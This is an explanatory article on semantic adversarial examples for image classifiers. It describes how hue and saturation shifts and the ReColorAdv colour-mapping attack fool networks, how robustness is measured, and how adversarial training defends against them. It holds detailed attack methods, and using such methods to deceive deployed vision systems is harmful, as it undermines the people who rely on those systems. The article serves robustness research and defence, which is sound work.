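# Colour, texture and attribute changes as adversarial attacks on image classifiers

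## What a semantic adversarial example is

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input deliberately built to make the program return a wrong label. According to the 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute, two research groups independently found an effective way to build them in 2013. They used the model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each pixel changes, to search for an alteration that changes the label. The alteration is often too faint for a person to see.

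In a semantic adversarial example, the attacker changes a property that people have a word for, such as the colour of a car, the texture of a surface or the hair colour in a portrait. The change can be large and easy to see. The classifier gets the object wrong even though people still recognise it. These failures matter for security and show where a classifier's way of telling objects apart differs from a person's.

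Calling a classifier's output wrong requires a standard of comparison. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Elsayed and colleagues, warns against defining adversarial examples by their departure from human judgment, because under that definition no adversarial example could fool a human. The paper instead uses the label that people gave to the clean starting image. That label usually still applies after a faint pixel change, but somebody has to check it after a large edit.

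### The Lp bound

Most definitions add a limit on how far the attacker may go. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the usual definition as three conditions on an original image $x$ with correct label $c_x$, an altered image $\hat{x}$ and a classifier $F$:

$$F(x) = c_x, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c_x, \qquad D(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon.$$

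The classifier gets the original right, gets the altered image wrong, and the distance $D$ between the two stays below a threshold $\varepsilon$. For $D$, researchers mostly choose an Lp norm of the difference:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - \hat{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The sum runs over all $d$ numbers in the image, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). With $p=2$, the norm is Euclidean length. As $p$ grows towards infinity, the norm approaches the largest change to any single number, which is the L∞ norm. A third measure, L0, counts how many pixels changed.

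The thresholds are small. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, uses 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the L∞ threshold is 4/255. These figures assume pixel values from 0 to 1, so 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

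Suppose an attacker repaints a red car green, changing its RGB value from (204, 51, 51) to (51, 204, 51). Two of the three channels change by 153 steps, about nineteen times the L∞ limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, each of those changes is 0.6, so the L2 distance for a single pixel is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.85$, which already exceeds the limit of 0.5 for the whole image. The repainted car is therefore far outside both limits, even though people would still recognise it as a car.

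The limits have to be this tight because an Lp attacker may change every pixel independently, and large independent changes turn a picture into noise. A recolouring applies one rule to all the pixels. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) point out that such a rule preserves the relations between pixels, including the shape boundaries and shading that people use to recognise things. Their RGB attack could change each channel by up to 0.1, about 25/255, and they judged the results almost indistinguishable from the originals. A full repaint changes the colours much more and is not meant to go unnoticed.

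Two images can therefore look alike without being close in an Lp norm. Small rotations and shifts, for example, barely alter a picture for a human viewer but change its pixel values enormously. Sharif and colleagues showed that images close in an Lp norm can also look different. They asked 399 people to label original images, ordinary adversarial examples, and images that were equally close to the originals but made to mislead people too. When about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits were changed to mislead people, their accuracy fell from 95% on the originals to 3%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 91% to 36% at an L∞ distance of 0.1, and from 93% to 57% at an L2 distance of 6. The CIFAR-10 distances are about three and twelve times the limits that Croce and colleagues later adopted, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. The evidence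 that Lp bounds exclude images that look alike is therefore stronger than the evidence that they include images that look different.

### Putting human judgment in place of the bound

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, dropped the distance altogether. The usual attack looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ with $F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$. They wrote $\Omega$ for the human visual system and posed a different problem:

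$$\text{find } x^* \quad \text{such that} \quad \Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F(x^*) \neq F(x).$$

Human judgment of the image stays the same and the classifier's output changes. Nothing limits the number of pixels that move, or how far.

Nobody can compute $\Omega$. An attacker can evaluate an Lp distance millions of times in a search, but cannot ask a person to judge the image at every step. Each practical attack therefore needs a rule that its designers believe will keep human judgment fixed. Hosseini and Poovendran based their rule on the "shape bias" in human cognition, people's tendency to name objects by shape more than by colour. They shifted the colours of the whole picture while holding its brightness component constant. Only tests with human viewers can show whether such a rule preserves $\Omega$.

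Another problem with the formula is that it compares the classifier's new output with its old output, which may have been wrong. An edit that makes the classifier label a previously misclassified picture correctly would therefore satisfy both conditions. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only images that have one correct label and that the model labels correctly before the edit.

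An attack can also do without a starting image. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which an attacker may submit any picture that every human judge calls unambiguously a bird or unambiguously a bicycle. The attacker wins if the model confidently gives the other answer, but the model may abstain when unsure. "Unrestricted" has since become a common name for attacks without an Lp bound, including those that edit an existing picture.

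### Three demands on the edited image

In a semantic adversarial example, one might want the object to keep its label, the image to look natural, and the edit to go unnoticed. Papers on these attacks often describe their images as "natural" or "imperceptible" as though either word covered all three requirements.

An altered image can keep its label, look natural, and be hard to tell from the original, but it can also meet only some of these conditions. A bright purple deer keeps its label but does not look natural. A car recoloured green keeps its label and looks natural, but anyone who has seen the original notices the change at once. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel normally meets all three conditions. Hosseini and Poovendran exclude from their definition an attack that uses an image generator, because its pictures look natural but may show a different class of object.

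What an altered image must preserve depends on who will see it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker needs. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past an automatic copyright filter and keep the fight watchable. The viewers are watching for free and will tolerate odd cropping or a border, so only the content has to survive. A banned person who walks past face-recognition cameras and human guards needs a face that arouses no suspicion, but the guards have no original to compare it with. In the strictest case, a person must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a compelling real example of this case and found none, though they grant that a less visible change can still help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery.

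"Unnoticed" can be read strictly or leniently. In the strict reading, a viewer cannot tell the edited image from its original. Fazlija and colleagues use a lenient reading, in which people rate single images on how modified they look, and the average rating for edited images must fall within a set tolerance of the average for real ones. This criterion is similar to naturalness but not identical. ImageNet contains old, badly lit photographs that look odd to a modern viewer although nobody has tampered with them, so edited images are compared with the collection they came from rather than with an ideal photograph.

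The 2018 formula includes only the first requirement. In their text, Hosseini and Poovendran also ask for smooth, natural-looking results, partly because several defences filter out noise-like perturbations, which a smooth recolouring doesn't contain.

### Four ways to write a colour

An attack that changes colour needs a way to measure it, and the choice of measure affects which changes count as small. The table gives the car's two colours in four systems, calculated with the standard conversion formulas for ordinary screen colours (sRGB) under a daylight white point.

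| Colour | RGB | HSV | CIELAB | CIELUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 204, 51, 51 | 0, 0.75, 0.80 | 46.2, 59.1, 37.1 | 46.2, 116.5, 25.1 |
| Green | 51, 204, 51 | 0.33, 0.75, 0.80 | 72.3, −66.6, 60.8 | 72.3, −62.4, 80.7 |

RGB describes a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. Most classifiers take their input in this form, but the distance between two colours in RGB corresponds only weakly to the difference a person sees, and no single channel represents brightness.

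HSV expresses the same information as hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 (red) through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation measures colourfulness, with 0 for grey, and value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. Turning the car from red to green moves the hue a third of the way around the wheel and leaves saturation and value unchanged, which makes HSV convenient for an attacker who wants to alter colour but preserve shape. But value is a crude measure of brightness. It is 0.80 for both paints, while perceived lightness, the first number in the CIELAB column, rises from 46 to 72 on a scale from 0 to 100. An edit that holds value fixed can still make parts of a picture look much lighter or darker.

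CIELAB and CIELUV use one number for lightness and two for colour. In CIELAB, the second number runs from green (negative) to red (positive) and the third from blue to yellow. CIELUV defines lightness the same way but uses different formulas for the other two numbers. Their designers wanted the straight-line distance between two colours to match the difference people perceive. The match is rough, and a later formula, CIEDE2000, corrects the distances in CIELAB. Laidlaw and Feizi ran their recolouring attack in both RGB and CIELUV. In one example they show, the RGB version left bright green blotches, while the CIELUV version looked realistic.

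### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label. NIST reports that recent black-box methods succeed with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial images against a substitute model, which avoids a query search on the target, and then tries them on the real model. This often works because different models tend to share weaknesses.

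An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are therefore harder, just as black-box attacks are harder than white-box ones. Gilmer and colleagues use this as a check on published results. If a defence appears to hold up better against untargeted attacks than targeted ones, or against white-box attacks than black-box ones, the evaluation is probably faulty.

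Papers on these attacks often report two scores, attack success rate and robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, and it depends on which images are counted. If a model labels 60 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 30 of those 60, the success rate is 50% when only the 60 are counted and 70% when the 40 existing errors are included. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that the model still labels correctly under attack, which is 30% in both cases.

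Robust accuracy is strictly defined over every permitted change, but no attack tries them all. Croce and colleagues stress that a measured figure is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can only lower. Their benchmark uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run in sequence, but it searches only within Lp limits. The reliability of a robust accuracy figure for recolouring therefore depends on the strength of the recolouring attack used to measure it.

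### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), by Madry and colleagues, sets this out as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the inner step searches the permitted set $\Delta$ for the change that maximizes the model's loss $L$, its measure of error. The outer step adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss on that altered image, under the original label. Training repeats both steps many times. When $\Delta$ is an Lp ball, the result is an Lp-robust model, but the procedure does not expose it to changes outside the ball, such as the green car.

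Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the adversarially trained models scored on average 7.59 percentage points lower than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The most robust of them labelled 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Those figures describe resistance to small pixel changes, which Croce and colleagues call a necessary but not sufficient form of robustness.

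### Two attacks called SemanticAdv

*SemanticAdv* (2019), by Qiu and colleagues, introduced an attack that uses an image generator to edit attributes of a picture, such as the hair colour in a portrait. Fazlija and colleagues use the same name, shortened to "SemAdv", for a very different attack, the colour-shifting method that Hosseini and Poovendran published in 2018. Below, "SemanticAdv" refers only to Qiu and colleagues' attack, and Hosseini and Poovendran's method is called the hue-shift attack.

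## Shifting the hue and saturation of a whole image

The hue-shift attack changes the hue of every pixel in an image by the same amount, and does the same with saturation. It is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the label that the model returns for each recoloured version, not gradients or confidence scores.

### Two numbers for a whole picture

A program can't check whether people would still judge an image the same way, so Hosseini and Poovendran used a condition it could check. They converted the image to HSV and required every pixel to keep its value (brightness) component. They reasoned that value holds the object's structure, while hue and saturation hold only its colour.

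This rule alone permits too much. An attacker who picks a new hue and saturation for each pixel separately gets visible noise. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore used a single hue shift $\delta_H$ and a single saturation shift $\delta_S$ for the whole image, and posed this problem:

$$\min |\delta_S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \begin{cases} x_H^* = (x_H + \delta_H) \bmod 1 \\ x_S^* = \text{clip}(x_S + \delta_S,\, 0,\, 1) \\ x_V^* = x_V \\ F(x^*) \neq F(x) \end{cases}$$

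A hue that passes 1 starts again from 0, while "clip" keeps saturation between 0 and 1. For example, the red car from the colour table has HSV coordinates (0, 0.75, 0.80). A hue shift of one third and a saturation shift of −0.25 make it green and less saturated, with RGB value (102, 204, 102).

The optimisation problem penalises large saturation shifts because they leave the picture grey or garish. Hue shifts carry no penalty, so half a turn of the colour wheel counts as no worse than a slight tint.

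Hosseini and Poovendran used random search, with at most $N = 1000$ trials per image. At trial $i$, counting from 0, their program draws $\delta_H$ uniformly from the whole circle and $\delta_S$ uniformly from the range $-i/N$ to $i/N$. It stops as soon as the model's label changes. The first trial therefore changes only the hue, and the saturation range widens with each failure. In a full run, about a third of the trials shift saturation by less than 0.1, and only about five shift it by more than 0.9. The search favours small saturation shifts but does not minimise them, because it returns the first shift that works, even if a smaller one would have worked with another hue.

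### Results on CIFAR-10

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked three networks. The first was VGG16, a standard convolutional network with 16 layers, and the second was the L∞-trained model of Madry and colleagues. The third was a VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran had trained on both original and colour-shifted images. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, assuming that images the model already got wrong stay wrong.

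| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Correct images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% | 94% |
| Madry and colleagues' model | 87.3% | 8.4% | 90% |
| VGG16 with colour-shifted training images | 89.9% | 69.1% | 23% |

(For the L∞-trained model, the paper's introduction gives 8.6%, but its table and results section both give 8.4%.)

In the published examples, VGG16 labels a recoloured airplane "dog" and a recoloured frog "ship". Training against small pixel changes, bounded in L∞, gave almost no protection. Hosseini and Poovendran ran that test partly to show that their method does not work by adding noise, which the L∞-trained model should resist. The result is limited evidence for this, because a hue shift can change pixel values by far more than the L∞ limit used in training.

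A single trial, with a random hue and no change of saturation, fooled VGG16 on more than 14% of images. Hosseini and Poovendran do not say whether this includes the 6.4% that the model misclassified before any colour change. Either way, one random hue shift is a fairly mild test, and the attack gets most of its success by trying many colours and keeping one that the model misclassifies.

They also tried to make VGG16 assign particular wrong labels to images it had classified correctly, and succeeded in 35.4% of attempts, a high rate for a search over only two numbers. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong labels, so on average an image could be recoloured to get about three of them.

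Hosseini and Poovendran trained the third network as a defence against their attack. Each pass through the training data included the original images and copies with random shifts drawn from the full range of hue and saturation. This is data augmentation rather than adversarial training, which would search for the shifts that hurt the model most. It still raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 69.1%, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.7 percentage points. Hosseini and Poovendran doubt that the network learned anything deeper about the objects and expect it to remain vulnerable to other kinds of semantic change, but they did not test this. Later defences train on colour changes chosen to cause errors.

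### Value is not brightness

The attack's plausibility constraint depends on the claim that fixing value preserves the structure of the picture. But value ignores the eye's much greater sensitivity to green light than to blue. Relative luminance takes this into account. For red, green and blue light measured from 0 to 1, it is

$$Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.$$

Pure yellow is full red plus full green, which gives a luminance of about 0.93. Pure blue has a luminance of about 0.07. Both have value 1 and saturation 1, and they are opposite each other on the colour wheel. Rotating the hue by half a turn therefore divides a pure yellow object's luminance by about thirteen, without changing anything the constraint measures.

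If a yellow object stands against a blue background, a half turn of hue makes the object dark and the background light. Hosseini and Poovendran distinguish their images from photographic negatives, which people find harder to recognise. But for pure colours, a half turn of hue gives the same result as a negative.

A hue shift can also nearly erase an edge in luminance. Suppose a red sign has a yellow stripe. Their luminances are 0.21 and 0.93, so the stripe stands out clearly in a black-and-white photograph. Shifting the hue by a third of a turn makes the sign green and the stripe cyan, with luminances of 0.72 and 0.79, and the stripe almost disappears from the photograph. The edge is absent from the value channel both before and after the shift, because all four colours have value 1.

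A uniform increase in saturation can also produce speckle in grey areas that looked smooth. The RGB colours (200, 199, 199) and (199, 200, 199) look like the same grey, but the first has a red hue and the second a green one. Raising saturation by 0.5 turns them into (200, 99, 99) and (99, 200, 99), a plain red and a plain green. The search reaches saturation shifts of this size only in its second half, and the luminance changes are smaller in photographs with muted colours. Even so, some of the attack's successes may come from the structural damage these two effects cause, and the CIFAR-10 results do not separate those successes from errors caused by colour alone.

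In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues reversed the colours of pictures while holding luminance fixed. To do this, they measured the light their monitor emitted, converted each picture to a colour space based on the receptors in the human eye, and reversed its two colour channels. Six people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and assigned it to one of 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "car". People and three ImageNet networks performed similarly, and the researchers class the reversal as a comparatively minor distortion.

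The networks did much better here than 5.7%, but fixed luminance is only one possible reason. Geirhos and colleagues applied one reversal to each picture and did not search for a colour that would make the network fail. They also used broad categories, so confusing two breeds of dog did not count as an error. Running the hue-shift search with luminance held fixed would show how much of the attack's success depends on changing light and dark.

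### Classes that depend on colour

Allowing an attack to shift hue by any amount treats every hue as equally acceptable for every object. This is reasonable for a car but not for a lemon, because less than a tenth of a turn of the colour wheel gives a lemon the colour of an orange, and ImageNet has a class for each. A person who hesitates over the recoloured fruit can still see its shape, but colour was part of the evidence for the original label, and the attacker has replaced it with evidence for another.

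Colour helps people recognise natural objects such as fruit but makes little difference for man-made ones such as airplanes, according to experiments by Tanaka and Presnell reviewed in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020). *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) found a similar split in a network tested on greyscale pictures. The network did no worse on seats or electronic equipment and only 3% worse on wheeled vehicles. The training pictures showed these objects in many colours, so the network had learned to recognise them by other features. Green snakes, by contrast, are hard to tell from similar classes without colour.

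Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, found more direct signs that classifiers associate colours with classes. They adjusted a network that colours greyscale photographs until a classifier returned a label of their choice, and did not require the colours to be realistic. When the target was "golf cart", the whole picture took on a green tint, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. When the target was "tench", a fish, a grey road turned blue. A classifier that uses such cues will often be right on ordinary photographs, because the colours do tend to appear with those classes.

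CIFAR-10 suits the claim that recolouring an image leaves its label intact, because none of its ten classes has a defining colour. But its images are only 32 pixels wide, and the usual colours of the sky behind an airplane or the water around a ship may help both people and models recognise a blurred shape. Shifting the whole image changes those colours too. Hosseini and Poovendran judged from their examples that the objects stayed recognisable, but they report no test with human viewers. The 5.7% figure rests on the assumption that the original label still applies to every altered image. Fazlija and colleagues later had people rate images that this attack produced from ImageNet photographs.

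### Larger images and more classes

Bhattad and colleagues used the hue-shift attack to try to make a standard ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, give ImageNet pictures chosen wrong labels. It succeeded only 1.20% of the time, and they call its images unrealistic. The rate is low because the search covers only two numbers, while ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for each picture. Even if the recoloured versions of a photograph received a dozen different wrong labels, a randomly chosen label would be among them only about 1.2% of the time. The result shows that the attack is poor at causing a chosen error, but it is weak evidence about how easily the attack causes any error at all. Bhattad and colleagues describe that success rate only as "non-trivial".

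*ColorFool* (2019) introduced an attack that recolours chosen regions and compared it with a re-implementation of the hue-shift attack. The hue-shift images transferred to other models better than those from any other attack tested, including ColorFool, but the hue shift severely distorted the colours of every region.

More recently, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) measured in *The Shape of Events* how hue rotation affects accuracy on ImageNet when nobody searches for the worst angle. They rotated the hue of whole images in steps of 36 degrees and averaged accuracy over the ten positions, including the unrotated one. A standard ResNet-34 scored 73.9% on the original images and averaged 61.8% over the ten positions. An L∞-trained version fell from 66.0% to 50.6%, the largest drop among nine models. Kihara and colleagues suggest that adversarial training discourages the use of fine texture and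 may make a model rely more on colour. The L∞-trained model did worse than the standard one on this test, but on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of both kinds of model had collapsed, so any such difference would have been hard to see.

Kihara and colleagues also tested images with the colour removed. The standard model scored 62.4% on greyscale images, compared with about 60.5% averaged over the nine rotated positions. Unlike an HSV rotation, greyscale conversion roughly preserves luminance. The small gap therefore suggests that the average drop in score comes mainly from the absence of the right colour, and that altered luminance adds little. This may not hold for the worst angle for a particular image.

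Their results also complicate the appeal to shape bias, because they show that a network can rely more on shape and still depend on colour. One of the nine models was trained partly on pictures repainted in the style of artworks, a method meant to make networks use shape. When shape and texture pointed to different classes, it classified by shape 43% of the time, about twice as often as the standard model. Yet its average under hue rotation was 62.3%, almost the same as the standard model's.

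Hue shifts also affect models that give written answers to questions about images. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes 493 images with questions whose answers do not depend on colour. The researchers made nine versions of each image by shifting the hue of the whole image, the object in question or the largest unrelated region by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and people removed images with unnatural results. A model scored on an image only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. Scores for 32 models ranged from 38.7% to 86.2%, with GPT-4o at 46.2%. These scores overstate the effect of colour because models also lost credit for images they got wrong before any recolouring. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its score on the same images rose to 69.9%, so at least some of its errors were not due to information missing from the recoloured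 images.

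## Applying one colour-mapping function to every pixel

The hue-shift attack can adjust only two numbers, and nothing stops it from turning the sky green. Laidlaw and Feizi also apply a single rule to the whole picture, but they let the attacker use almost any function from old colours to new ones, provided that no colour changes much.

Researchers call a definition of the permitted changes a threat model. An ordinary pixel attack uses an additive threat model, in which each pixel $x_i$ gets its own change $\delta_i$. In Laidlaw and Feizi's functional threat model, the attacker picks one function $f$ and applies it to every pixel:

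$$\text{additive: } (x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n)$$

$$\text{functional: } (x_1,\dots,x_n) \to (f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

The attack applies the same colour-mapping function $f$ to every pixel, so two pixels of the same colour still match afterwards. The hue-shift attack is a special case in which $f$ adds one number to the hue and another to the saturation.

A single function can still ruin a picture by turning one shade of green purple and leaving the next shade alone, so that a lawn looks spotted. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore add two conditions. No colour may change by more than a set limit, and similar colours must change in similar ways, so if green pixels get lighter, yellow-green ones should too. They considered requiring only that similar colours stay similar, but rejected this because a function could then wipe out the picture by turning every colour into the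 same one.

### How ReColorAdv finds its function

ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's functional attack on image colours, is a white-box attack that usually works in CIELUV. A program cannot search through every possible function, so ReColorAdv defines $f$ on a grid of colours, with 16 levels of lightness and 32 levels along each of the two colour axes. For each of the 16,384 grid points, the attack stores a shift, which is the distance and direction that colour moves.

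Most colours in a picture fall between grid points, inside a small box with a grid point at each of its eight corners. ReColorAdv shifts each of these colours by a weighted average of the shifts at the corners, with more weight on nearer corners, a method called trilinear interpolation. If a colour is a quarter of the way across its box in lightness and halfway across in the other two directions, the four nearer corners each get a weight of 3/16 and the four farther corners each get 1/16.

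Laidlaw and Feizi rescale each CIELUV coordinate to run from 0 to 1 and let it change by at most 0.06. This allows a change of 6 units out of 100 in lightness and 12 units in each of the two colour coordinates, which run from −100 to 100 in their formula. Their appendix gives the limit for the colour coordinates as 3 units instead of 12. The limit only has to be enforced at the grid points, because the shifts between them are averages of permitted shifts and so are also permitted.

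ReColorAdv can only tint the red car from the colour table, because turning it green would take a shift of about 179 units along the first colour axis. But a tint is still a large change by the standards of pixel attacks. With a limit of 12 units, a medium grey with RGB value (119, 119, 119) can become (149, 131, 118), which changes the red channel by 30 steps, nearly four times the usual L∞ limit of 8.

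The second condition, smoothness, is hard to enforce exactly, so the attack treats it as a cost. Write $s_j$ for the shift at grid point $j$, $N(j)$ for its neighbours on the grid, and $g_i(\tilde{x})$ for the score that the model gives class $i$ on the recoloured image $\tilde{x}$. With $y$ as the correct class, the attack solves

$$\min_f \; \max\Big(g_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{i \neq y} g_i(\tilde{x}),\, 0\Big) + \lambda \sum_j \sum_{k \in N(j)} \|s_j - s_k\|_2 .$$

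The first term is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and it reaches zero when the model's prediction is about to change. Laidlaw and Feizi print this difference with the opposite sign, which would reward correct predictions and must be a slip. The second term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.05$, grows when neighbouring colours move differently. The attack follows the gradient for 300 steps, cuts back any shift that exceeds the limit, and keeps the best result.

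The grid holds 49,152 adjustable numbers, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The rule that pixels of the same colour must change in the same way is a weak restriction on pictures this small, because few pixels have exactly the same colour. Keeping the recolouring even therefore depends largely on the smoothness penalty, and the attack can incur a larger penalty if that changes the label.

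### Why CIELUV instead of RGB

Laidlaw and Feizi also ran ReColorAdv in RGB. They preferred CIELUV because a single limit in CIELUV allows roughly the same visible change for every colour, and because the attacker can treat lightness and colour differently. For example, they made the grid coarser for lightness because a finer grid sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and its dark parts purple.

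The CIELUV version was also stronger, leaving an undefended CIFAR-10 model with 3.0% accuracy compared with 5.9% for RGB. In shorter runs of 100 steps, CIELUV left 4.4% accuracy, while YPbPr, a colour system for video, left 2.6% and a modified HSV left 2.1%. Laidlaw and Feizi rejected these two stronger options because neither matches human perception well.

People can still see many of the changes that the CIELUV limit allows. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people an ImageNet photograph and its attacked version one after the other, for a second each. At the 0.06 limit, participants called 42% of these pairs different, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs.

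### Adding pixel changes to a colour change

Laidlaw and Feizi proved that combining a functional attack with a pixel attack can produce images that neither attack can produce alone.

Suppose a picture has two grey pixels, 0.5 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel attack may change each by up to 0.03, and the functional attack may multiply both by one number between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker using both methods can dim the picture by 10%, which gives (0.45, 0.72), and then add 0.03 to the first pixel to get (0.48, 0.72).

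The pixel attack alone cannot produce this result, because the second pixel has changed by 0.08, more than the limit of 0.03. The functional attack alone cannot either, because the two pixels need different multipliers, 0.96 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The general proof uses the same construction and needs at least one pixel brighter than 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, so that dimming it by 10% changes it by more than the pixel limit.

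The combined attack can reach more images partly because it is allowed a larger total change. It can lower the 0.8 pixel to 0.69, while the functional attack alone can lower it only to 0.72. The theorem does not show that the additional images fool a classifier or look unchanged. Laidlaw and Feizi estimated how visible the changes were using LPIPS, a distance between images calculated from a neural network's internal activations. LPIPS agrees with human judgments better than Lp distances do. Combining colour and pixel changes caused many more errors, while LPIPS increased only a little and sometimes decreased.

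### Results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi trained models against ReColorAdv, StAdv (a spatial attack that moves pixels short distances), a pixel attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255, and combinations of the three. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training designed for small pixel changes. Each column of the table is for one model, headed by the attack used in its training, and each row gives the percentage of images the models labelled correctly under one attack. "Colour" means ReColorAdv in CIELUV unless the label gives RGB.

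| Attack | No attack | Colour | Pixel | Spatial | Colour + spatial | Colour + pixel | Spatial + pixel | All three | Pixel (TRADES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 92.2 | 88.7 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 82.1 | 88.9 | 84.4 |
| Colour (RGB) | 5.9 | 43.5 | 74.9 | 16.9 | 31.7 | 36.3 | 66.9 | 30.6 | 81.3 |
| Colour | 3.0 | 45.8 | 50.6 | 8.0 | 23.0 | 19.5 | 42.7 | 17.2 | 59.2 |
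| Pixel | 0.0 | 5.7 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 7.5 | 35.4 | 7.3 | 53.6 |
| Spatial | 0.9 | 3.6 | 16.0 | 26.2 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 3.5 | 26.6 |
| Colour + spatial | 0.8 | 3.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 2.8 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 17.5 |
| Colour + pixel | 0.0 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 5.2 | 12.2 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| Spatial + pixel | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

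ReColorAdv alone removes most of the undefended model's accuracy but leaves the TRADES model with 59.2%. The pixel attack lowers the TRADES model's accuracy further, even though TRADES trains against pixel changes and not colour changes. Combining colour and pixel changes reduces its accuracy to 22.0%, and adding spatial changes reduces it to 5.7%. TRADES has the best result in nearly every row, but part of its lead may come from its network, which is wider than the ResNet-32 used in the other columns.

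Training against all three attacks at once did not help much. The resulting model had only 3.6% accuracy under the combined attack, and it was less accurate against each single attack than a model trained on that attack alone. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that combined attacks need more search steps because they have more parameters to adjust. The researchers used 100 steps in training and 300 in testing, so the training may have relied on weak examples.

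The test attacks also missed some errors. The model trained on colour and pixel changes had 2.7% accuracy under the spatial attack but 4.6% under all three attacks combined. Its true accuracy under the combined attack cannot be above 2.7%, because an attacker who may use all three methods can choose to use only the spatial one. Search length also mattered for TRADES, whose accuracy under ReColorAdv was 64.8% after 100 steps and 59.2% after 300. A longer search might lower it further.

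### Small colour changes and Lp-robust models

ReColorAdv does far less damage to L∞-trained models than the hue-shift attack, which left one with 8.4% accuracy. The most likely reason is that ReColorAdv makes much smaller colour changes than a half turn of the colour wheel. Training against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel already covers slight tints, because the attacker can shift every pixel in the same direction. ReColorAdv goes beyond those tints, but apparently not far enough to remove all the protection.

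Laidlaw and colleagues later repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, ResNet-50. ReColorAdv lowered the accuracy of an L∞-trained model from 86.8% to 54.5% and that of a TRADES model from 84.9% to 60.6%, close to the earlier results. Training on ReColorAdv kept accuracy under the attack at 65.0%, better than training on pixel changes. The first study found the opposite, so neither result seems to be a general rule. Perceptual adversarial training, which uses LPIPS to limit the training attacks, kept accuracy as high as 71.0%.

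Models were harder to protect on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from every tenth ImageNet class. ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of a model trained against L∞ pixel attacks from 81.7% to 37.5%, while a pixel attack limited to 4/255 cut it to 55.7%. The colour attack did more damage here, though the pixel limit was half the one used on CIFAR-10. Pixel training still helped considerably, since an ordinary model was 2.4% accurate under ReColorAdv.

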